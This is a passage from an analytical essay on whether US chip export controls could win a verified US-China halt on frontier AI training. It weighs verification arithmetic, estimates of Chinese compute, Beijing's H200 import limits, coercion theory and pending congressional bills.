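McGuire's deal also requires Washington to restrain its own AI when it is further ahead than ever. The one reason he gives why it might is that terrorists could use a dangerous model from either country, so the United States will eventually need Chinese cooperation. That could justify modest American concessions in return for Chinese safeguards on what developers release, but not a halt, which requires a leader to give up much more, as in the worked example.

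*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests why waiting for a bigger lead could backfire. Before anyone knows who will win, two rivals can agree that the winner will share power, because each values a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of having everything. Once one of them has built superintelligence, it no longer has any incentive to share. As the American lead grows, Washington gets closer to having no incentive to share.

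McGuire could use the same reasoning to reply. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning everything might still prefer a guaranteed 80 percent share, so a large lead need not prevent a bargain while the outcome remains uncertain. The lead would make the bargain less equal, but McGuire accepts this and says China would have little leverage in the negotiations.

A halt may also suit the leading country better than an agreement that lets its rival catch up, because it preserves the lead. The United States could stop when it was 24 months ahead and keep that lead for as long as both countries complied. Beijing could object to this, so Washington would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to older models or a share of the profits.

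### Fear of reprisal and verification

McGuire says that any agreement with China today would be "impossible to verify". He expects that if the US had a larger lead, Beijing would comply for fear of being caught, because superior models would let Washington detect cheating. He does not explain how the models would do this. Better AI might help analysts search satellite images and shipping records, or help hackers get into Chinese networks. But it would not show how many chips are in a building that inspectors cannot enter, and a secret training site with no outside connection would be hard to hack.

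Fear of American AI could make China hide its activities more carefully instead of stopping them. Inspectors who learned where China's data centres were and what they did would also be collecting information useful for an attack, and Beijing would worry about this more if it were already afraid. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security, a risk that Gan's model leaves out.

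Maximum pressure also leaves Washington less to threaten, because the United States cannot punish cheating by imposing chip controls that are already in force. It could still impose other sanctions, attack Chinese computer systems or resume the race. Resuming the race may be punishment enough, since a China that is far behind would expect to lose.

The best case for a larger lead is that it gives Washington more time to notice cheating and respond. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to the follower, cheating undetected is worth 3.2, and a race that resumes because the leader caught it is worth 1. A 32 percent chance of detection is then enough to make cheating unattractive:

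(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32

Inspectors can deter a follower that needs 12 months to catch up even if they would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. By keeping Chinese compute low, the controls could therefore make a halt workable with imperfect inspections. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which assumes a US lead of about seven months, likewise suggests that a larger gap would allow terms that are harder to verify.

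Gan's model does not favour a larger lead in every respect:

- The time to respond shrinks during a halt, because both countries keep adding chips. If compute doubles every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. To prevent that, Washington would have to restrict China's chips during the halt as well, or both countries would have to stop adding them.
- A follower that expects to do badly in a renewed race has less to gain from complying. If the leader would win 60 percent of the control at stake instead of 50, the detection chance needed to deter the follower rises from 32 to 43 percent. The last date at which an agreement holds moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9.
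- A very weak follower cannot hold the leader to the agreement. With Gan's numbers, a follower that would win less than a third of the control does better by waiting than by racing again after the leader cheats. Its threat to resume is then empty, and no amount of monitoring deters the leader.

The last effect is a problem for McGuire's claim that a China far behind in AI would trust a deal enough to sign it. Beijing would be accepting inspections and limits from a country it could not punish for breaking the agreement. He could reply that China would be exposed to American AI without a deal too, so even an unreliable limit would be better than none. That may be enough reason for Beijing to accept modest limits it can abandon without losing much, but it is less convincing for a halt that requires China to reveal its chips.

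In ChinAI, Ding argues that tighter chip controls will also undermine cooperation on safety, especially if governments come to rely on monitoring devices inside the chips. He allows that the controls may still be worthwhile, but says their supporters should acknowledge this drawback.

### Pressure and talks in November 2026

The Trump administration came close to trying McGuire's combination of pressure and dialogue in November 2026. On November 16, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi, it announced the restrictions on renting chips abroad. US officials said the controls were not open to negotiation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese officials to raise them anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The new rule fell short of maximum pressure,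 since China could still buy H200s with a licence.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But the summit went ahead, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport. Afterward, Trump said the two would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On November 24, China extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and other materials until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

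The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks the new restrictions give Beijing a reason to keep negotiating. China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", she said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If she is right, Beijing is negotiating for relief from the controls, which McGuire would exclude from the talks. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see the administration fighting internally and did not know whom to talk to.

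These events show that Washington can tighten the controls without ending the dialogue, but not that tightening produced it. The two governments had agreed in May to resume AI talks, four months after Washington loosened its rules on the H200. They added the incident channel in September, and by November 10, before the new restrictions, Bessent already expected an exchange of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China was still far from the 18-month gap at which McGuire expects it to bargain.

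## How much the controls hold China back, and for how long

Withholding chips gives Washington leverage only while China wants them and cannot replace them. Estimates of Chinese output suggest China cannot replace them this decade. Beijing's interest in them is harder to judge, because it has spent most of 2026 keeping out chips that Washington was willing to sell.

### China's output of AI computing power

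McGuire gave no calculation for his claim that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. But *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which he had published in December 2025, compares Huawei with Nvidia by multiplying the number of chips each is likely to make by the performance listed in its public roadmap. In the median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, while Nvidia makes 6.75 million and about 10 million. Huawei then produces under 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. If Huawei makes twice as many chips, the figures are 4 percent and 2 percent. The percentage falls even though Huawei's production doubles from 2026 to 2027, because Nvidia also makes more chips and improves them faster.

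According to The Decoder, Anthropic's May 2026 paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's aggregate compute at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures match McGuire's high case, so they are probably not independent evidence.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, arrived at a similar figure by a different route. Most advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI therefore estimated how many Huawei chips each source of memory could support in 2026:

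- 750,000 with a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms already make in quantity
- 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in during 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 with other smuggled HBM

On paper, these 1.5 million chips have the processing power of 880,000 H100s, the chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output for the year to equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the range. The stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 0.5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1 percent as much in 2028.

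Both estimates use Huawei as a stand-in for China, which makes China look weaker than it is. The market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million AI accelerator cards from Chinese suppliers in 2025, about 812,000 of them from Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. But even if the other suppliers matched Huawei's output in 2026, China would make less than 8 percent as much compute as Nvidia alone.

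Some analysts expect China to catch up sooner. *Escape Velocity*, from the technology research firm Futurum, puts Chinese HBM one generation behind the best and calls the gap "one cycle, not one decade". Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, so quantity matters more than quality for now. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory to grow from about 3 times to 9. Nvidia's total compute output would then still be about 100 times Huawei's, down from about 200.

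Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory industry grows much faster than analysts expect. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least 13 times what Huawei makes now. The controls can therefore keep China far behind even as it gains enough compute to train very large models without American chips.

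### Why a large home share fits a small world share

TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. They can do this while making only a few percent of the world's AI compute because the US and Chinese governments keep most foreign chips out of that market.

Suppose Chinese firms make the equivalent of 1 million H100s in a year and the rest of the world makes 24 million, of which China gets 250,000. Chinese firms then have 80 percent of their home market and 4 percent of world output. If China bought another 5 million foreign chips, Chinese firms' share of the home market would drop to 16 percent, even though they made as many chips as before. A rise in that share is therefore weak evidence that China can do without American chips.

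Counting chips instead of compute also makes Chinese suppliers look stronger than they are. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects them to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136 percent more than in 2025, and to take about 13 percent of the world market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but that each has about a seventh of the rated performance.

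The market researchers also disagree about Chinese suppliers' share of the market in 2025. IDC gives them 41 percent and Nvidia 55 percent, whereas TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers together only 34 percent, according to The Korea Times. They may be counting different classes of chip. TrendForce's own figures show the Chinese share rising from 66 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026, but comparing IDC's 2025 figure with TrendForce's 2026 figure would suggest that it nearly doubled.

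### From a chip gap to a model gap

China's AI models are much closer to American ones than its chip output would suggest. McGuire puts the gap at eight months, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes about seven. Such figures usually measure how long a Chinese model takes to match the score of an earlier American one, so they depend on the test chosen. They also exclude models that American companies have built but not released.

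McGuire reports that the compute used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. If a model's ability depended only on the size of its training run, a developer with less compute would be behind by:

months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(4.2)

| US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 8 |
| 8.6 | 18 |
| 17.6 | 24 |
| 25 | 27 |

On this rough measure, a 25-fold gap in chip production would put China more than two years behind. An eight-month gap implies that Chinese developers are working as if American developers had only 2.6 times their compute.

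Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers use many chips made elsewhere, including the 2.2 million cards that IDC says Nvidia shipped to China in 2025, as well as chips they rent abroad or smuggle in. They also copy American models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder. American companies also spread their compute over many projects and users, so their largest training runs need not be 25 times the size of Chinese ones.

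The 18-to-24-month lead McGuire hopes for is therefore arithmetically plausible but would be hard to achieve. Chinese developers' effective compute would have to fall by 70 to 85 percent relative to American developers', or by less if Washington also stopped the copying.

### Beijing's limits on the H200

Soon after Washington eased its rules on the H200 in January 2026, TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2026) predicted strong demand from Chinese cloud companies. Washington eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing held the chips back. In May, Lutnick testified that Nvidia had not completed any sales and that Chinese policy was preventing them.

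Beijing began to relent in July, when it told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). The first deliveries arrived in August. Washington had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

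By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100, so these chips equal about two-thirds of the processing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce all year. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

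Chinese companies are behaving as if they are short of compute, which counts against the explanation that Beijing limits imports of Nvidia's H200 chips because China no longer needs them. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow who studies Chinese technology, said that Beijing had become more confident in its own industry, according to an article republished by The Korea Times. But CNA reported that by late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the US allows them to buy. Bessent's remark in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s is poor evidence of low demand, since Beijing decides how many they can import.

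The evidence better fits a government that fears dependence on American chips more than delay in AI. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) reports that Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers, and AI developers to use Chinese chips for inference. Beijing lets in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) expected these imports to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while self-sufficiency remained the goal. On this reading, the controls still hurt China, but Beijing values American chips less because Washington could cut them off again.

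McGuire offered a third explanation for Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 in 2025, calling it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then approved a better chip, which supports him. But Beijing restricted that chip too, and export controls did not come up when Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI safety in September 2026. If Beijing were holding out for even better chips, it would have had good reason to raise the controls.

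China needs American chips more for large training runs than for inference, and a halt by both countries would stop those runs. China would then have less use for the chips, so the prospect of buying them would be a weaker reward for agreeing to halt.

### Whether the controls wear out

Critics say the controls destroy US leverage by forcing China to build substitutes. Phil Kerpen, president of the advocacy group American Commitment, argued in The Washington Times that Washington had "practically begged Beijing to fund a domestic competitor to Nvidia". He said the controls and Chinese retaliation had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent in 2022 to zero in 2025. IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards contradicts the zero, at least for the year as a whole, but Chinese suppliers have certainly grown. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip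 revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion.

The controls could also speed up China's switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips by leading Huawei to improve its software. Developers have used Nvidia's software, CUDA, for years, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI points out that the controls push more work onto Huawei's chips, which exposes faults that Huawei can fix, and better software then attracts more developers. Epoch AI thinks this cycle has barely started, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

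Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that strict controls now add little to China's drive for self-reliance. Beijing identified chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and has spent tens of billions of dollars on its chip industry. It knows that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, and a temporary pause in the controls does not change that. Bresnick argues that selling chips to China lets Beijing have both American compute now and its own industry later. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a durable structure in which one senior official oversees both a central science and technology commission and the group that directs research money to "bottleneck technologies".

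Events in 2026 mostly support Bresnick. Washington eased the H200 rules, and Beijing responded by rationing imports and continuing its push for Chinese chips. But the easing came after more than three years of controls. Chan thinks the first round, in 2022, may have surprised Beijing. The controls may have strengthened China's resolve then, even if easing them now would not weaken it. Beijing's quotas also don't show what Chinese companies would have bought on their own. The companies had asked for more than twice as many H200s as Beijing was planning to allow, and without the quotas they would presumably have spent some of their Huawei money on Nvidia chips.

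The dispute also lumps together controls that have different effects. Banning finished chips gives Chinese suppliers more customers, while banning equipment and memory limits how many chips they can make. Epoch AI expects the limits on advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, to keep Chinese factories from getting beyond roughly 5-nanometre technology before the end of the decade. Huawei cannot meet current demand, so extra customers cannot raise its output much until China makes more high-bandwidth memory. The leverage from chip controls should therefore decline slowly over the next two years and faster after that, if the equipment controls hold.

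One way to test the critics' claim is to look at when China decided to expand. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Washington restricted HBM in December 2024. If CXMT had already planned an expansion on that scale, the restriction did not cause it. If it made those plans afterwards, the critics have a stronger case, although the worldwide AI boom would have encouraged CXMT to expand anyway. A second test is to compare products. Bresnick notes that Chinese firms have become more competitive in older types of chip, which the strictest controls do not cover. If China is replacing imports of those chips as fast as imports of AI chips, controls are probably not the main cause.

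The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad is another test of whether pressure speeds up China's switch to its own chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. If pressure does speed up the switch, Chinese developers that lose rented chips should move large training runs to Chinese hardware over the next year or two. If they train fewer or smaller models instead, the controls are holding China back in a way it cannot yet avoid.

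Huawei's output in 2027 should be an especially good indication of how quickly American leverage is shrinking, because its foreign high-bandwidth memory will probably have run out. An earlier teardown of its leading chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. If chips made in 2027 contain only Chinese parts and Huawei is still increasing production quickly, American leverage is shrinking faster than Epoch AI forecasts.

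## Whether the United States could offer to lift the controls

American leverage will probably shrink as China makes more of its own chips, so a plan to trade the controls for a halt has to work within a few years. Beijing would have to believe that the controls will stay if it refuses a halt and end if it accepts one. The United States would therefore need to offer assurance, a believable promise to lift the controls if China complies.

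### Threats and assurances

A threat gives someone a choice only if a promise comes with it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example "One more step and I shoot", which works only if the listener also understands "And if you stop I won't."

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages someone from acting, from compellence, which pressures someone to act. A halt would require China to stop something it already does, so pressure to obtain one is compellence. Compellence needs a definite demand and a deadline, because otherwise the target can always put off complying. The promise to leave the target alone if it complies is also harder to prove than in deterrence. A guard who threatens to shoot anyone who crosses a line confirms that promise every day by not shooting the people behind it. Someone who orders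 an opponent back a mile must show that he won't then demand a second mile, and a long record of keeping his word may be the only way to show this in advance.

Chip controls resemble a blockade, which does little harm on the first day and more as time passes. Schelling describes a case in which such pressure worked. In June 1945, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army, which depended on American supplies, would get no more until it left the valley. The army withdrew. Truman had made one demand, and anyone could see when the French had met it.

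The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 had no such clear condition. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly recounts that Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and that Washington deliberately kept Tokyo guessing about its oil policy. When Japanese negotiators offered concessions in late August, President Roosevelt added two conditions, then ten more in November. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war. Pauly grants that no theory of coercion fully explains the decision of such a militaristic government.

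Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma: steps that make a threat more convincing make the promise to withdraw it less so. By various counts, American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, according to Pauly's *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to the same book. He gives three reasons why targets expect punishment even if they comply:

- The other side backs several demands with the same punishment, so meeting one brings no relief. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway.
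- Somebody else can impose the punishment. The Reagan administration tried to separate the nuclear issue from apartheid, until Congress passed its own comprehensive sanctions.
- Complying can reveal past misdeeds and so invite new punishment.

Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes assurance from reassurance. A government giving assurance wants the other side to believe that it will carry out its threat, but only if the other side fails to comply. Reassurance means acts of restraint meant to show that one has no hostile aims. Offering to lift the controls in return for a halt would be assurance, while lifting them as a goodwill gesture would be reassurance.

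### A test for the controls

The worked example shows how much assurance could matter. At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, refusing a halt costs China 35 if Beijing is sure that a halt would end the controls. It costs only 5 if Beijing expects them to continue and to make a halt worth 30 less. Between those extremes, refusing costs China:

5 + 30 × p

Here p is Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington would lift the controls and keep them lifted. When p is 50 percent, Beijing loses 20 by refusing. If Washington doubled the harm to 60 but the added hostility lowered p to 25 percent, Beijing would still lose 20 by refusing, so Washington would gain nothing from the extra pressure.

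Assurance matters less if the controls would hurt China less during a halt, when its developers would have less use for American chips. If controls that outlasted a halt hurt China by only 10, refusing would set it back 25 even if Beijing expected no relief. Schelling recognized that an opponent who moves out of range by complying needs no promise. But relief would then be a small reward, worth at most 10.

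A bargaining chip is a capability or restriction that a government holds partly in order to give it up in a negotiation. For the controls to be a bargaining chip in talks about a halt, four things should be true:

1. Beijing knows which limits on its AI would end the controls, and by when it must accept them.
2. Beijing cannot get the controls eased at a lower price.
3. The president can lift the controls and keep them lifted while China complies.
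4. No other reason would keep the controls in place after a halt.

### What Washington has asked of Beijing

Washington has not publicly told China which limits on AI would end the controls. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) pointed out that neither Biden nor Trump had explained how secure an American lead would have to be before the controls could ease. In May 2026 Greer called the controls "fluid" and said they depended on the threats, on what was commercially available and on what the Chinese could already do, according to Reuters' *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*. Under the last of those criteria, China could get the controls loosened by making better chips, but not by limiting its AI development.

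In September, Greer said the trade talks did not cover the most advanced chips because they are "the crown jewels of American technology" and the way the United States stays ahead in the race for superintelligence, according to Reuters' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). In Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to an easing of the controls, which is far short of offering to halt, according to former Biden officials cited by The Korea Times.

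Bessent ruled out a pause on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, suggests an optimistic reading, in which Chinese cooperation could change the American position, and a pessimistic one, in which it would not. Bessent predicted what China would do but did not say that the United States would stop if China did. If Trump means his remark that whoever wins AI wins, the pessimistic reading is more likely, because he would then see Chinese restraint as a chance to win.

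McGuire would keep the controls out of the safety talks and names no condition for lifting them. This is consistent with his aim of denying China chips, which does not require assuring China that the controls could be lifted. But supporters of maximum pressure who adopt his approach cannot also treat the controls as something Washington might give up.

### Easing the controls for money and minerals

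Washington has eased controls that it had justified on national security grounds, but not in return for limits on AI. In August 2025 it allowed sales of the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and it later set a 25 percent share for the H200. Greer said the H200 decision balanced national security against the benefits of overseas markets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. Tencent had approval to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies.

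These decisions support the view that controls are negotiable, but they also reduce what the United States could get in return for lifting them. The revenue share comes out of the chipmakers' sales, so Beijing did not have to concede anything to get the H200. A government that can get chips this way has little reason to accept a halt in exchange for them.

The suspension of the affiliates rule is a better precedent, because each side gave something up and renewed its part a year later. Schelling's long record of kept promises would have to start with exchanges like this one. In September Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said that Chinese officials would see any new control as a breach of the truce and that Beijing had probably sought assurances about this at the summit, according to an article that The Korea Times republished. Less than two months later, with the truce still in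 place, BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad. Washington could reply that it was closing a loophole in an older control, but Beijing could still see the new rule as a demand for a further concession.

### Congress and the next president

The main chip controls are regulations, which BIS can change without a vote in Congress. That let Trump reverse the H20 ban in three months, and it would let his successor restore any controls he lifted. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his promise alone would cover little more than two years.

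Congress may soon limit what the president can promise. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three bills to the annual defence act. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that this was the last approval the bills needed to get into the final package. Congress still had to pass the act, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

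| Bill | What it would do | What it would mean for an offer |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation better than the H200, and their equivalents; restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres | The president could not offer those chips while the ban lasted |
| MATCH Act | Direct officials to negotiate with allies over limits on chipmaking equipment, then impose controls that reach foreign firms | Easing the limits could require agreement from Congress and allied governments |
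| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Little direct effect, since it does not ban sales |

Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues, writing two days earlier, describe it as permanent. An 18-month minimum starting in December 2026 would keep the ban in place until at least June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. Only Congress could end a permanent ban.

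The administration has become less willing to resist such bills. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence act. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. In 2026 the White House added provisions on foreign data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act, although by mid-November it had not endorsed the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The bills have sponsors in both parties, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, also wants the chip restrictions in the final defence act. Congress could therefore undermine an AI agreement, as it undermined Reagan's attempt to separate the nuclear issue from apartheid.

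Controls written into law can also outlast their usefulness. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting for the 1998 defence act, which classified commercial satellites as munitions after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He expects the new bills to push customers away from American chips in the same way. The argument is weaker for chips than for satellites, since China probably can't replace the best American chips this decade. But a ban that is hard to repeal could still be in force when it no longer has much value in a negotiation.

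Congress could also make an American promise more credible by passing a law under which certain controls lapse once inspectors confirm a halt. Such a law would bind later presidents as well. The Obama administration secured legislation that limited Congress's role in sanctions relief before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues mention such a clause in the current bills.

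### Whether a halt would remove the reason for the controls

If the controls exist to keep the United States ahead in a race, as Greer says, a verified halt would remove that reason while it lasted. The military reasons that BIS gives would remain, because the Chinese armed forces could still use advanced chips to run existing models or design weapons.

A halt would also create a new reason to restrict chips, because a country needs them for breakout. Suppose Washington rewarded China by letting it buy 880,000 chips, the number Washington had approved by May. Running all year, they would supply about 7.7 billion chip-hours. The forbidden run of 216 million chip-hours described earlier would need less than 3 percent of that. Chips sold under an agreement would at least be easier to count than smuggled ones, since inspectors would know how many had arrived and where they had gone.

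Some controls would be easier to offer than others. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad is mainly meant to hinder the training of advanced models, so a halt would remove most of the reason for it. Rented chips also stay outside China, and Washington can press the data centres to cut off Chinese customers if Beijing breaks the agreement. Offering chipmaking machines would be much riskier, because Chinese factories could keep using them after a deal collapsed. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put into law a restriction that Washington could otherwise trade relatively safely.

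Sorting the controls by purpose would be a version of what Pauly calls disentangling demands, in which each punishment is tied to one demand, so meeting that demand brings relief even while other disputes continue. American negotiators did this with Iran when they separated nuclear sanctions from missile sanctions. Beijing may be open to the approach. In a post before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Washington to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, according to the Center for American Progress.

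### What would make an offer credible

Supporters of a trade can reply that a measure adopted for one purpose can later serve another. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Kennedy administration secretly offered to withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, although it had not put them there to exchange them for Soviet missiles in Cuba. It withdrew them six months later. BIS presented the affiliates rule as a way to stop evasion, and within weeks Washington was trading the rule's suspension for rare earths. The official purposes of the controls do not include an AI agreement, but that does not prevent a future president from offering to lift them for one.

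The Cuban case also supports Pauly's emphasis on assurance. He cites evidence from Russian archives that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba even without the missile trade.

To make a credible offer on chips, the president would have to specify which controls he would lift, the limit on training, and the date by which both sides must accept inspectors. He would also need Congress to agree in advance, and he would have to stop easing the same controls in exchange for revenue or minerals. Carrying out a small part of the bargain early would give Beijing some evidence that Washington keeps its promises.

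An offer would also have to cover smuggled chips. A halt requires China to declare all its chips, and declaring smuggled ones would expose the companies that bought and sold them. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, on the Entity List. Chinese companies would expect similar treatment unless Washington promised an amnesty. Schelling notes that tax agencies and libraries offer amnesties for the same reason, to recover unpaid taxes and overdue books.

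The promise need not be perfect, because Pauly finds that targets accept a greater risk of betrayal when the punishment they hope to avoid is worse. Washington would want to be able to restore the controls if China cheated, but the easier that was, the less Beijing would trust the promise. One compromise would let Washington restore them only after inspectors from both countries, or a neutral body, had reported a violation.

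## How the controls affect trust

A promise to lift the controls works only if Beijing believes it. People on both sides of the dispute accept that the controls have already cost some Chinese trust, but they mean several things by the word. To trust another government can be to believe that:

- its aims are limited, and it wants safety more than dominance
- it will keep this particular agreement, whatever its aims
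- the monitoring works, and would reveal a breach early enough to respond

Inspections can replace most of the trust that an agreement would otherwise require. In the worked example, with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and even odds of winning, and without inspections, each country had to be about 77 percent sure that the other would comply. If inspectors caught nine in ten attempts to cheat, and the open race then resumed at the old odds, each country would need to be only about 8 percent sure. If they caught half, it would need to be 38 percent sure.

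These figures depend on how good each government thinks the inspectors are. Governments cannot form that judgment from the inspections themselves. They would have to test the equipment, which they may distrust for technical as well as political reasons.

Inspectors also cannot show what a government would do with an advantage. This matters less during a working halt, because a government with hostile aims has little chance to act on them. It matters a great deal before the halt, when Beijing decides whether the proposal is a trap, and again when the halt might end. In questions for pause advocates that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball asks who would decide that the two countries had met the agreed conditions, and what would happen if only one of them thought so. Even if inspectors accounted for every chip, that dispute could remain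 unsettled.

### Spirals and deterrence

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how such situations get worse and contrasted a spiral model with a deterrence model. According to a teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models wars result from governments choosing a policy they wrongly believe will make the other side comply.

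In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility even though they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats and takes the other's threats as proof of aggression, so concessions would calm the conflict. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how far others will go to resist it. Concessions encourage it, and firmer threats might stop it. Jervis illustrated the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second.

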